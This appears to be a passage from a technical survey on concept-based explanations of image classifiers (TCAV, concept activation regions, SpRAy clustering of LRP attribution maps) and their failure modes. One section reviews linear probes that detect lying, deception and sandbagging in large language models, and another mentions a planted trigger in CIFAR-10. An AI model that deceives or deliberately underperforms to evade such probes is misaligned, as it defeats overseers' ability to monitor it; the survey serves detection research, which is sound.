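The paper tested the smooth score on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redrawn CAVs per setting. The version with $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$ had the lowest variance of the four methods compared. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed.

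A more worrying problem is that a CAV built from pooled pictures may partly represent species, because some attributes are common in certain species and rare in others. The researchers built a second, balanced direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the differences. The share of photographs with a positive slope could differ considerably between the two directions. For some of the smooth scores, the error measured against the balanced direction rose slightly as the sample grew, because random error had previously made the systematic difference harder to see. The paper concludes that smoothing cannot remove this kind of confounding.

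The smoothed score does not measure the importance of a concept either. If every gradient in the class set were a thousand times smaller, $S$ and $\tau$ would shrink by the same factor and the score would stay the same.

### Separating a concept from describing it

The direction in which a linear classifier best separates the concept set from the random set can differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept appears.

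In a simple example, a layer has two numbers. Stripes add 1 to the first number and don't change the second, so the true direction is $(1,0)$. The picture's brightness $b$ varies widely and adds the same amount to both numbers. A picture with stripes then has the activation $(1+b,\,b)$, and one without has $(b,\,b)$. The classifier can remove the effect of brightness by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives 1 with stripes and 0 without. Its direction is therefore $(1,-1)$, or $(0.71,-0.71)$ after scaling to length 1. This direction detects stripes perfectly, but it is 45 degrees from the true direction.

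Now let the logit be $h=a_1+2a_2$. Adding stripes raises it by 1, but moving along the classifier's direction changes it at a rate of $0.71-1.42=-0.71$. The TCAV score is therefore 0 when it should be 1, wrongly indicating that stripes count against the class in every photograph, even though the classifier is 100% accurate.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) propose a pattern-based CAV to avoid this error. They predict the activation from the label rather than the label from the activation. With only two labels, the resulting CAV is the difference between the two labels' average activations, which Visual-TCAV also uses. In the example, if the average brightness is the same in both sets, it cancels and the difference is $(1,0)$.

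Experiments on networks for skin lesions, hand X-rays and synthetic birds compared pattern-based and classifier-based CAVs. In each dataset, pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp on a picture of a lesion, provided a true direction for comparison. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the pattern-based CAV was closer to the true direction, while the classifier-based CAV was better at separating the images. Rescaling the activations before training improved the classifier-based CAV, but it was still further from the true direction than the pattern-based one.

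This supports using averages, although the setting favours them. When researchers insert a concept into otherwise similar images, the difference between the averages should be close to the insertion's average effect. Researchers can't isolate the stripes in real photographs of zebras so cleanly. If striped pictures in the example are also brighter by 0.5 on average, the pattern-based CAV becomes $(1.5,\,0.5)$ before scaling and includes some brightness, whereas the classifier's direction stays at $(1,-1)$. A pattern-based CAV therefore handles unrelated variation well, but it also includes anything that tends to accompany the concept.

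It is unclear how often the choice of method for calculating a CAV matters in practice. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* reports that different methods gave very similar directions, but its experiments had no true direction to compare them with. If the method trains a classifier, the direction also depends on the classifier's settings, particularly the strength of the penalty on large weights.

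Averages are also faster to compute. *FastCAV* (2025) subtracts the average of all the pictures, concept and random together, from the average of the concept pictures. *α-TCAV* shows that the result is the pattern-based CAV multiplied by $N/(N+n)$, so the direction is the same. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* reports that this calculation is on average about 46 times faster than training a classifier.

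### Concepts that need more than one direction

All these methods assume that a single direction can represent the concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example in which it can't. A network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras must separate the four classes, but it doesn't have to put the two striped animals on the same side of a boundary.

The activations might sit at the corners of a square, with zebras at $(1,1)$, tigers at $(-1,-1)$, lions at $(1,-1)$ and cows at $(-1,1)$. A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so the last layer can distinguish the four classes, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. Subtracting the average plain activation from the average striped one doesn't give a direction either, because both averages are $(0,0)$.

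Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region, the concept activation region (CAR). They measure how close an activation $a$ lies to the $n$ concept examples $a_i^+$ and to an equal number of examples $a_i^-$ without the concept:

$$\rho(a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(a,a_i^+)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(a,a_i^-).$$

The function $K$ is large when two activations are close and small when they are far apart. A positive $\rho$ means that concept examples outweigh the other examples near an activation. In practice, a support vector classifier with the same $K$ sets the boundary of the concept region, which can curve and enclose several separate clusters. The global score, TCAR, is the share of the class's examples whose activations fall inside the region.

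According to Crabbé and van der Schaar, regions describe the location of concepts more accurately than CAVs, and TCAR scores agree better with human labels of which concepts occur in which classes. CAR solves a real problem with the first step of TCAV, but TCAR does not measure whether the network uses the concept, which the second step was meant to test. The agreement with human labels is evidence that the network represents the concept, but weaker evidence that the network uses it, because the formula for TCAR does not contain the logit. If every horse in the class set stands on grass and the layer represents grass well, the TCAR score of "grass" for "horse" will be close to 1 even if all later layers ignore grass.

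### Layers, entanglement and location

A direction that separates the examples well may still change from layer to layer, or represent more than the concept it is labelled with. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examine three such problems. For many of their tests they built Elements, a set of generated images of small shapes whose colour, texture, position and other properties they control.

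The first test is whether the CAVs for one concept agree across layers. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activation $a_1$ of an earlier layer into the activation $a_2$ of a later one. Two CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every input,

$$f(a_1+v_1)=a_2+v_2.$$

A step towards stripes in the earlier layer would then have exactly the same effect as a step towards stripes in the later one. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if $f$ consists of a linear part, a constant and a part that repeats with period $v_1$. A trained network is unlikely to have this form. In a ResNet-50, the CAVs for "striped" agreed more closely than random directions did, but some error remained even when the researchers adjusted the later CAV to fit the earlier one.

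TCAV scores can also disagree between layers, which a user who tests only one layer would not notice. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in another, though the shape CAVs had test accuracies above 93% in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement as $|2p-1|$, where $p$ is the share of layers whose score lies above that of random CAVs. This measure is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of classes and concepts in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Layers split evenly in only 5.5% of cases for Elements and 2.1% for ImageNet, but in 23% and 14% of cases, respectively, the measure was 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

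A CAV is entangled when it also represents a concept other than its own. Strictly, a CAV for "red" is entangled with "triangle" if every example with a triangle scores higher along it than every example without one. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colours and shapes were independent; in the second, only triangles could be red; and in the third, red and triangle always occurred together. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar with each version and were nearly identical in the third. CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

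In the second version, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is not part of the definition of that class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 images that contained striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably doesn't use red and that the score is misleading. The accuracy shows that the network can recognise striped triangles of other colours, but red could still raise the logit, because every red shape in this version is a triangle and red is therefore good evidence for one. Images of striped red squares would help to show whether it does, but the dataset contains none.

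The third problem is that a CAV can depend on location, for example by responding more strongly to stripes on the left of an image than to stripes on the right. In a convolutional network, each entry of the CAV corresponds to a position in the image, so the researchers could map the length of the CAV's part at each position. When the stripes in the concept examples were only on the left, the map was strongest on the left. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", the CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while the scores for those on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. A concept set in which the object is always in the same place can therefore give a score that applies only to that place. Users can also use this effect to test whether a network treats a concept differently in different positions.

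### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues then applied all three checks to a ResNet-50 network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The concepts included medical signs, such as irregular streaks, and possible shortcuts, such as a ruler in the picture. They trained each CAV on 70 concept images and repeated the training with 30 different random sets.

With random images as the contrast, CAVs for the medical signs had accuracies of only 50–65%, close to chance. The researchers therefore contrasted each sign with images that doctors had labelled as lacking it, which raised the accuracies to 60–75%. But the CAV for regular vascular structures was then most similar to the CAV for irregular vascular structures, its opposite, probably because the two shared contrast images. This did not happen with random contrast images.

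Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful TCAV scores. This was hard to tell from the scores alone, because many of them agreed across layers, and irregular signs had high scores for the malignant class, as a doctor would expect. Users therefore need to check the CAVs themselves, even when the scores are plausible and consistent.

The CAVs for the possible shortcuts were more accurate, at 80–90%, but the conclusions were still weak. "Ruler" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in another, and the accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point. Nothing in the analysis showed which layer to trust. There was some evidence that dark corners had an effect, but the scores varied widely.

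They advise training CAVs in several layers, comparing the CAVs of related concepts, and mapping where each one responds. These checks can expose a bad CAV, but passing them does not prove that a CAV is good, because it may be entangled with a concept for which the user has no pictures.

### Different pictures of the same concept

Published studies often take their concept pictures from whatever labelled collection is available. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, called such a collection a probe dataset and examined the effect of changing it. They used two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

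For 32 concepts, they trained one CAV on each collection and measured the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The average was below 0.1, and for "rock" the cosine was slightly negative. For comparison, two random directions in 500 dimensions usually have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. Yet the CAVs detected their concepts well within their own collections.

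Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the concept "rock" in two picture collections can lead to almost unrelated directions in the same network. Part of this difference may come from the use of classifiers, since many different directions can separate the same pictures. They compared the CAVs and not the resulting TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show how often a user's conclusion would change.

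Other explanation methods had the same problem. One method fits a weighted sum of labelled concepts to the network's predictions. For hockey arenas, its most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. NetDissect, which gives concept names to individual units of a network, labelled 60 of 123 units very differently with the two collections. For example, it labelled one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

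Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is that the collections differ in content. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. The researchers recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, and say the explanations apply only to images from the same distribution as the probe dataset. This is a serious restriction for a hospital whose patients differ from those in the probe dataset. Tampering with the concept examples can also change the result.

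### Concepts that are harder to learn than classes

Explaining "bathroom" by toilets and showers suggests that the network first recognises these objects and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this order, because many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. They trained linear models to detect concepts from the activations of a standard image network and measured their precision on a scale adjusted for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes. With bird images, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

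"Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than each of the five main concepts in one explanation of it: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). The network probably can't derive "bathroom" from a screen door it can hardly detect. It may be using some other feature of bathrooms that occurs with screen doors.

This evidence is indirect because the linear models used a different network from the one being explained, although features from a network trained on scenes gave similar results. A concept may also be present in a form that a linear model cannot detect, as in the example with the four animals. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat ease of learning as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. A high TCAV score for a concept with a poor CAV therefore deserves little weight.

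### How many concepts people can use

A user could respond to all these problems by testing hundreds of concepts, but someone would then have to read the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each ten pictures. Participants in the concept groups ticked the concepts they saw in each picture, saw scores for four classes based on their answers, and then guessed which class the network had chosen. Another group saw example pictures of each class instead of concepts.

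| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | none asked for | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When shown more concepts, people took longer and overlooked more of them. Their predictions hardly changed and were only a little better than those of people who saw examples.

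Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, mainly because of what participants preferred. Participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after being told how well each one matched the network. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The prediction task did not go beyond 32 concepts, so we can't tell from it whether performance drops suddenly after that point. Participants had little experience of machine learning, and developers might accept longer lists. Still, a list short enough to read is more likely to leave out a concept that nobody thought to test.

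### Linear probes in language models

Researchers use the same kind of direction to study language models. They train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on a model's activations, for example to tell true statements from false ones. They usually test only whether the direction detects the concept, without TCAV's second step. In several recent studies, they test this on text that differs from the training examples and report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

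*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports tests of probes for different kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B, a large language model. The probes all scored above 0.95 on data like their training data. Probes for five of these kinds also worked well on one another's data, but a probe trained on another kind, called expectation-inverted lying, scored only about 0.28 on data for those five kinds.

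A probe can learn the wrong concept when its training examples fit two concepts equally well. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the instructions in the training examples call for the true answer, so the labels "true" and "what the instructions ask for" are identical. More data of this kind can't show which of the two the probe has learned, because the labels differ only when the instructions call for a false answer. On one version of the prompt, two probes that were both perfect on held-out examples of the original kind scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same new trials. The probe that scored 0.080 still separated the trials very well, but with the labels reversed. Accuracy on held-out pictures, the standard check for a CAV, has the same weakness when those pictures come from the same source as the training pictures.

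More varied training examples can help. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested deception probes on the Gemma 3 language models when the writing style changed, and attributed the probes' failures to narrow training data. Probes trained on several styles reached an average AUROC of 0.979–0.983 on unseen styles in both the 4-billion and the 27-billion-parameter model. However, a new style is a fairly mild change, since the text may still contain the same kind of deception.

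Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, kept the original training examples and restricted the probe to a few of the main directions in which the activations vary. They used another language model to predict, from examples for each direction, which directions were likely to carry over to new kinds of deception. For reports about insider trading, this selection closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one with the best choice of directions. It closed only 25% of the gap for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

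## How spectral relevance analysis groups attribution maps

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of, whereas SpRAy needs no list of concepts. A person looks at each cluster of attribution maps afterwards to work out what the classifier was responding to. This can uncover a shortcut that nobody suspected, if it occurs in the class set and leaves a recognisable pattern in the maps.

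### Dividing the score among the pixels

Lapuschkin and colleagues make the maps with LRP, which divides the classifier's score among the pixels. At each step back through the layers, a unit's share of the score, called its relevance, passes to the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed. Let $R_j$ be the relevance of unit $j$, and let $z_{ij}$ be the contribution of unit $i$ in the layer below, which is typically its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. The relevance of unit $i$ is then

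$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 6 and 2. Under the conservation rule, each unit passes on all of its relevance, so the pixel scores add up to the original score.

Conservation fixes the total but not how it is divided. If the two inputs contributed 3 and −1, the formula above gives them 12 and −4. For their neural network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a variant that treats positive and negative contributions separately, which gives 16 and −8. Another variant, the "flat" rule, ignores the contributions and gives each input 4. All three pairs add up to 8, so quite different maps of the same prediction can satisfy conservation.

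### From maps to clusters

The researchers ran SpRAy on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images, one class at a time. They first reduced each map to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the relevance inside each cell. This makes maps of different shapes comparable and speeds up the calculation. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 led to similar conclusions.

SpRAy then builds a graph with one point for each map. It links two maps if either is among the other's $k$ most similar maps, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps, or about 6 for 400 maps. SpRAy records the links in a table $W$, where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if they aren't. Replacing the 1s with the distances between linked maps made little difference.

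To find groups in the graph, let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that lists how many links each map has. The graph Laplacian is $L=D-W$, and SpRAy uses its normalised form,

$$L_{\mathrm{sym}}=D^{-1/2}\,(D-W)\,D^{-1/2},$$

which allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of images.

The matrix $L_{\mathrm{sym}}$ is easiest to understand when every map has the same number of links. Multiplying a list of values, one per map, by $L_{\mathrm{sym}}$ then replaces each value with that value minus the average value of the maps linked to it. If the result is the original list multiplied by a number $\lambda$, the list is an eigenvector and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is zero, linked maps all have the same value.

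Suppose six maps form two groups of three, with each map linked to the other two in its group and to none in the other group. If the maps in the first group have the value 1 and those in the second have the value 0, each map has the same value as its neighbours, so all the differences are zero and the eigenvalue is 0. Swapping the values gives a second, independent list that also has an eigenvalue of 0.

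Any further eigenvector has to vary inside a group. Give the first group the values 1, −1 and 0, and the second group zeros. The neighbours of the first map average −0.5, so its difference is 1.5. The second map's difference is −1.5 and the third's is 0, which is the original list multiplied by 1.5. Each group has two independent lists of this kind, so the six eigenvalues are

$$0,\;0,\;1.5,\;1.5,\;1.5,\;1.5 .$$

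The jump after the second value is called the eigengap, and it indicates two clusters.

Groups in real data are rarely this separate. If a single link joins one map in the first group to one in the second, the eigenvalues become roughly 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63. Only one is now exactly zero, but the largest jump still comes after the second. An analyst therefore looks for a few eigenvalues near zero, followed by a jump. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate the limit of this approach with points drawn from four bell-shaped distributions. The gap after the fourth eigenvalue remained when the distributions overlapped slightly but disappeared when they overlapped heavily.

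The eigenvectors also show which map belongs to which cluster. In the example with two separate groups, the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0 give every map in the first group the coordinates (1, 0) and every map in the second group (0, 1). A clustering algorithm such as k-means can then use these coordinates to assign each map to a cluster. An optional last step plots the maps in two dimensions with t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep similar items close together. The plot helps people see the groups but doesn't affect the cluster assignments.

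A person then has to look at the images and maps in each cluster and decide what they have in common, which is why Lapuschkin and colleagues call the method semi-automated.

### The source tag on the horses

The classifier that used the source tag in the horse pictures was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that turns small patches of a photograph into a long list of numbers and separates the classes with a linear boundary. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC. On horses, the two models had average precisions of 80.5% and 81.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant, so no one could have told from their test results that they worked differently.

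For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four clusters of horse maps:

| What the maps highlight | Images in the cluster |
|---|---|
| Horse and rider | The main group of horse pictures |
| Source tag | Portrait-oriented pictures |
| Wooden hurdles and other riding equipment | Pictures of show jumping |
| Source tag | Landscape-oriented pictures |

The researchers already knew about the tag from reading maps by hand, so the horse example shows that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut without using a description of it. This is easier to arrange than the discovery of an unknown shortcut.

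Two of the four clusters concern the same tag. Portrait and landscape pictures have different proportions, so after resizing, the tag probably covers different cells of the grid. SpRAy compares the cells, so it cannot detect that both patterns come from a tag. A cluster is a set of similar maps, and one concept can produce several clusters. A cluster can also combine concepts, as the first does with the horse and its rider.

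Lapuschkin and colleagues edited some pictures to test whether the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag that its maps highlighted. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled the car as a horse. Removing the tag left the neural network's output practically unchanged. Beyond these examples, the Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with the tag than in pictures without it.

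The evidence about the hurdles is weaker because nobody edited them out of the pictures to test their effect. Both models detected a larger share of the horses in pictures with hurdles than in pictures without them, but the maps suggested different reasons. The Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the hurdle, while the neural network's maps highlighted the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees.

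SpRAy found only one dense cluster in the neural network's horse maps and only one in the photographs themselves. The second result is a good argument for clustering maps, since the images alone did not reveal the groups. The comparison between the two models is less conclusive because the researchers used the flat rule for the lowest step of the Fisher vector classifier. This rule spreads relevance evenly over whole patches, which makes the classifier's maps coarser than the network's. Some of the difference in clustering could therefore come from the maps rather than the models, a problem that doesn't affect the editing tests.

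### The padding around the aeroplanes

SpRAy revealed a pattern in the neural network's attribution maps that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large gaps, and one small cluster contained maps that highlighted the top and bottom edges of the image.

The edges came from how they prepared the photographs. The network accepts only square images, so they shrank each photograph until its longest side was 256 pixels and filled the rest of the square by repeating the border pixels. A wide photograph of an aeroplane in a clear sky gained plain blue strips above and below, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane.

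To test this explanation, the researchers made the images square in five other ways. They mirrored the content at the border, cropped the image, or filled the gap with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. All five lowered the average aeroplane score for aeroplane pictures. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did.

A border of random noise is unlike anything in the training data, so the drop in the aeroplane score could partly result from the strangeness of the image. That is harder to argue for the pictures without aeroplanes. Filling their borders with a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. The effect was also weaker with strips on the left and right, as expected if the network had learned from wide photographs.

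Most of the positive relevance lay on the aeroplanes themselves, and Lapuschkin and colleagues say the network did not mainly depend on the border shortcut. They still expect many false alarms when a camera points at an empty sky. SpRAy helps to find minor shortcuts like this one, which barely show in test accuracy and are easy to miss in individual maps.

### Ranking a thousand classes

With 20 classes, a person can compare the eigenvalues of each class and inspect the suspicious classes. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million training images. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended SpRAy so that it automatically selects the classes a person should inspect first.

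They take the coordinates that the eigenvectors give to each map and cluster them in several ways, for example with different numbers of clusters. For each clustering $C$, they compute a separability score $R(C)$ with Fisher discriminant analysis. This technique looks for directions along which the centres of the clusters lie far apart relative to the spread inside each cluster. The score of the class is the average over the set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings:

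$$\tau=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C\in\mathbb{K}}R(C).$$

A high $\tau$ means that the maps of the class form clearly separate groups. The picture uses the same coordinates as the clustering, so the groups a person sees correspond closely to the cluster labels.

A simpler method, which skips the maps and looks for unusual activations, detected a planted trigger but largely missed a shortcut when Anders and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. To create the shortcut, they put a small grey patch on 25% of the aeroplane pictures. To create the trigger, they put the patch on 10% of all pictures and relabelled those "airplane". An existing outlier test separated the relabelled pictures perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. For the shortcut, its AUROC was only marginally above 0.5, the value for guessing.

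The difference makes sense, because a frog labelled as an aeroplane stands out among aeroplanes, while an aeroplane with a patch still belongs with them. The experiment explains why Anders and colleagues wanted to use attribution maps to find shortcuts. It does not show how well SpRAy would have performed on these pictures, because they tested SpRAy on other data.

One of those tests used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each digit in turn, the researchers coloured 20% of its images, left all other images white, and trained a network on the result. They then coloured every validation image. A network that had learned the colour as a shortcut would tend to give all these images the same label, so its accuracy would fall.

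For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy fell below 30%, and SpRAy separated the coloured images from the white ones. For 2 and 4, the network had hardly learned the colour, and $\tau$ was low. SpRAy was right for these seven digits. The network for 8 often labelled coloured digits as 8, but $\tau$ was close to zero. For 1, $\tau$ was high although colouring the images caused comparatively little confusion. The test was favourable, with a single obvious feature in a fifth of the class, yet SpRAy missed a shortcut that the network for 8 used.

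The test also depended on Anders and colleagues keeping the relevance of each pixel's red, green and blue values separate, because the shortcut was a colour. For PASCAL VOC, the researchers had added the three together. A user who doesn't know what the shortcut is can't know which information is safe to discard.

### What turned up in ImageNet

On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues examined the 20 classes with the highest $\tau$, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, and judged by eye whether each contained a likely shortcut. Among the top 20, a higher $\tau$ strongly indicated a likely shortcut. In the other two sets, where likely shortcuts were rare, ranking classes by $\tau$ was little better than chance. Even some of the lowest-scoring classes had a likely shortcut, so a low $\tau$ does not rule one out. This result is less secure than the one for coloured digits because it relies on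 the researchers' own judgement of the images.

The findings included a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, mannequin heads in pictures of stoles, two different watermarks on pictures of cartons, and a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes. The class "laptop" scored highly because it contained a large group of almost identical product images.

The researchers then pasted several of these features into every validation image of a 100-class subset. The jigsaw-puzzle cutting pattern made the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned network collapse. The garbage-truck watermark had only a slight effect, which surprised them because it had received high relevance and formed a clear cluster. A feature can contribute to one class's score without being strong enough to change the label of other images. The horse tag was strong enough, but nobody could have known this from its cluster.

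A cluster can also provide the concept set for a CAV. This combines the two methods usefully, since SpRAy finds the feature and the CAV gives its direction in the network. Anders and colleagues trained a CAV on images with and without the suspected shortcut. If $v$ is this CAV and $z$ is the average activation of the images without the shortcut, they can replace each activation $a$ with

$$a-v\,\big(v\cdot(a-z)\big).$$

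Every image then has the same value along $v$, so later layers can no longer use that direction to tell images apart. A second version adds the shortcut to images of all classes and continues training, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The network retrained this way reached about 50% accuracy with the jigsaw pattern in every image.

These corrections inherit the problems of CAVs. In one experiment, a CAV for a coloured pattern on ocarinas did not capture the whole pattern, and the corrected network still used part of it. The accuracy test did not reveal this, because the researchers had used the same CAV to add the pattern to the test activations. They noticed it by comparing attribution maps before and after the correction.

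### Rare and complicated shortcuts

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to label images by whether they contain a misleading feature. Many methods for correcting a network need such a label for each image, but these labels seldom exist and are laborious to assign by hand. They know of no other widely suitable way to get the labels automatically. They ran several correction methods twice, first with the true labels and then with labels from SpRAy.

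The first example of the method uses coloured digits. Half of the zeros were red, and all the other digits were white. SpRAy separated the maps of the zeros into two distinct groups, one for images that the network classified by colour and one for those it classified by shape. This is close to an ideal case, because the feature is simple and both groups are large.

Their main experiments were much harder. Most of the datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the misleading feature was almost perfectly correlated with the label. In one dataset of faces, for example, most smiling people had a bold watermark in the corner of the picture and most others had a faint one. Only 8 of the 400 smiling faces in the training set and 2 of the 100 in the validation set had a faint watermark.

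Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with severe imbalance between the groups. In their example, a network classifies people as blond or not, and gender is the misleading feature. No single part of the picture shows gender, so the network has to combine hints such as a beard, make-up and the shape of the chin. The maps therefore do not fall into clear groups the way they do for a watermark. Mislabeled images then affect any correction that relies on the labels.

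The graph partly explains the difficulty with small groups. With 400 maps, the original rule links each map to about six others. Suppose five nearly identical maps show the same rare strategy. Each has only four partners in the group, so at least two of its links must lead elsewhere, and the group cannot form a separate part of the graph, however distinctive its maps are. Seven maps are just enough, provided each one resembles the other six more than it resembles any of the remaining 393. A lower $k$ would allow smaller groups, but it would also make larger groups more likely to break up.

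In a medical dataset, the five images might all come from patients with the same rare condition. Finding no cluster for them would give an analyst little reason to think the network treats these patients normally.

### Shortcuts that cover a whole class

A very common shortcut can also be hard to find, because most of the maps may fall into one group. The Fisher vector classifier recognised almost all boats by the water below them. In its maps, water counted in favour of "boat", while boats that hid the horizon counted against it. SpRAy ranked this class as the second most suspicious after "horse", but most of its maps belonged to one main group, with one or two weakly connected subgroups.

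The same classifier recognised aeroplanes largely by plain background in the upper part of the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues could see this in the two-dimensional plot of the maps, though it was less apparent in the eigenvalues. Clustering finds differences within the class set, so if a network used the same shortcut for every image, all the maps could fall into one cluster, and the eigenvalues would look as normal as those of a network that always relied on the object. Someone therefore has to inspect the main cluster as well as the unusual ones.

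### Features that move around

SpRAy is well suited to the source tag, the padding and many of the watermarks because they have a fixed place in the image. If two resized maps each have a relevance of 8 in one cell and 0 elsewhere, the distance between them is 0 when the cells match and $\sqrt{8^2+8^2}\approx 11.3$ when they differ, however far apart they are. A bird that appears in a different part of each photograph can therefore produce maps that have little in common, even if the network recognises it in the same way every time. Larger cells make the distance less sensitive to small shifts, but they also blur small features.

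Features can also overlap. If a colour cast and a background texture cover the same pixels, a heatmap cannot show which of them the network used. In such cases, Delzer and Bender recommend computing attributions for a deeper layer, because separate parts of it may respond to the two features.

Anders and colleagues tried this on ImageNet and found that the best layer varied by class. The clusters for "laptop" and "mountain bike" separated best at the input, where the shortcuts were simple visual patterns. Those for "swimming trunks" separated best at an intermediate layer, where one cluster consisted of men's bare upper bodies. Deeper layers thus help with more complex features, but people cannot read relevance in a deep layer as a picture, so they have to guess the common feature from the images in the cluster.

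### Choices that change the clusters

SpRAy accepts maps from any attribution method, but its clusters can't reflect a feature that is missing from the maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues give an example from Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. As a network learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall, its LRP maps showed increasing relevance on the tunnel, while its gradient maps showed none at any stage of training. Clustering the gradient maps therefore could not have distinguished phases of the game by the relevance of the tunnel.

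Under the conservation rule, the relevance values in a map add up to the network's score. If two images have the same pattern of relevance but scores of 4 and 8, every cell in the second map is twice as large, and the distance between the maps reflects the network's confidence rather than its strategy. Rescaling the maps solves this, but it also removes information about how much a feature contributed to the score.

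The analyst must also choose the number of clusters. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the eigenvalues had clear gaps after both the third and the fourth value, so an analyst could have justified either three or four clusters. Averaging over several clusterings, as $\tau$ does, makes the ranking of classes depend less on this choice, but the analyst still has to settle on particular clusters before inspecting them.

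### Naming and judging a cluster

A well-separated cluster does not necessarily indicate a fault. When Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a recorded game of Breakout, the main clusters corresponded to the phases before and after the ball got behind the wall, and the network played well in both. In the class "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most to the separability score contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The cluster of bare upper bodies ranked third of 32, so an automatic rule that flagged only the most distinct cluster would have missed it.

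Sometimes only a specialist can tell whether a cluster is a problem. One of Delzer and Bender's datasets contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, and the task is to classify each follicle as early-stage or growing. Growing follicles are usually larger, but the stage depends on the layers of cells around the follicle, not its size. A cluster of large follicles labelled "growing" would look reasonable to someone who did not know this.

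## What examples of a class can show about other inputs

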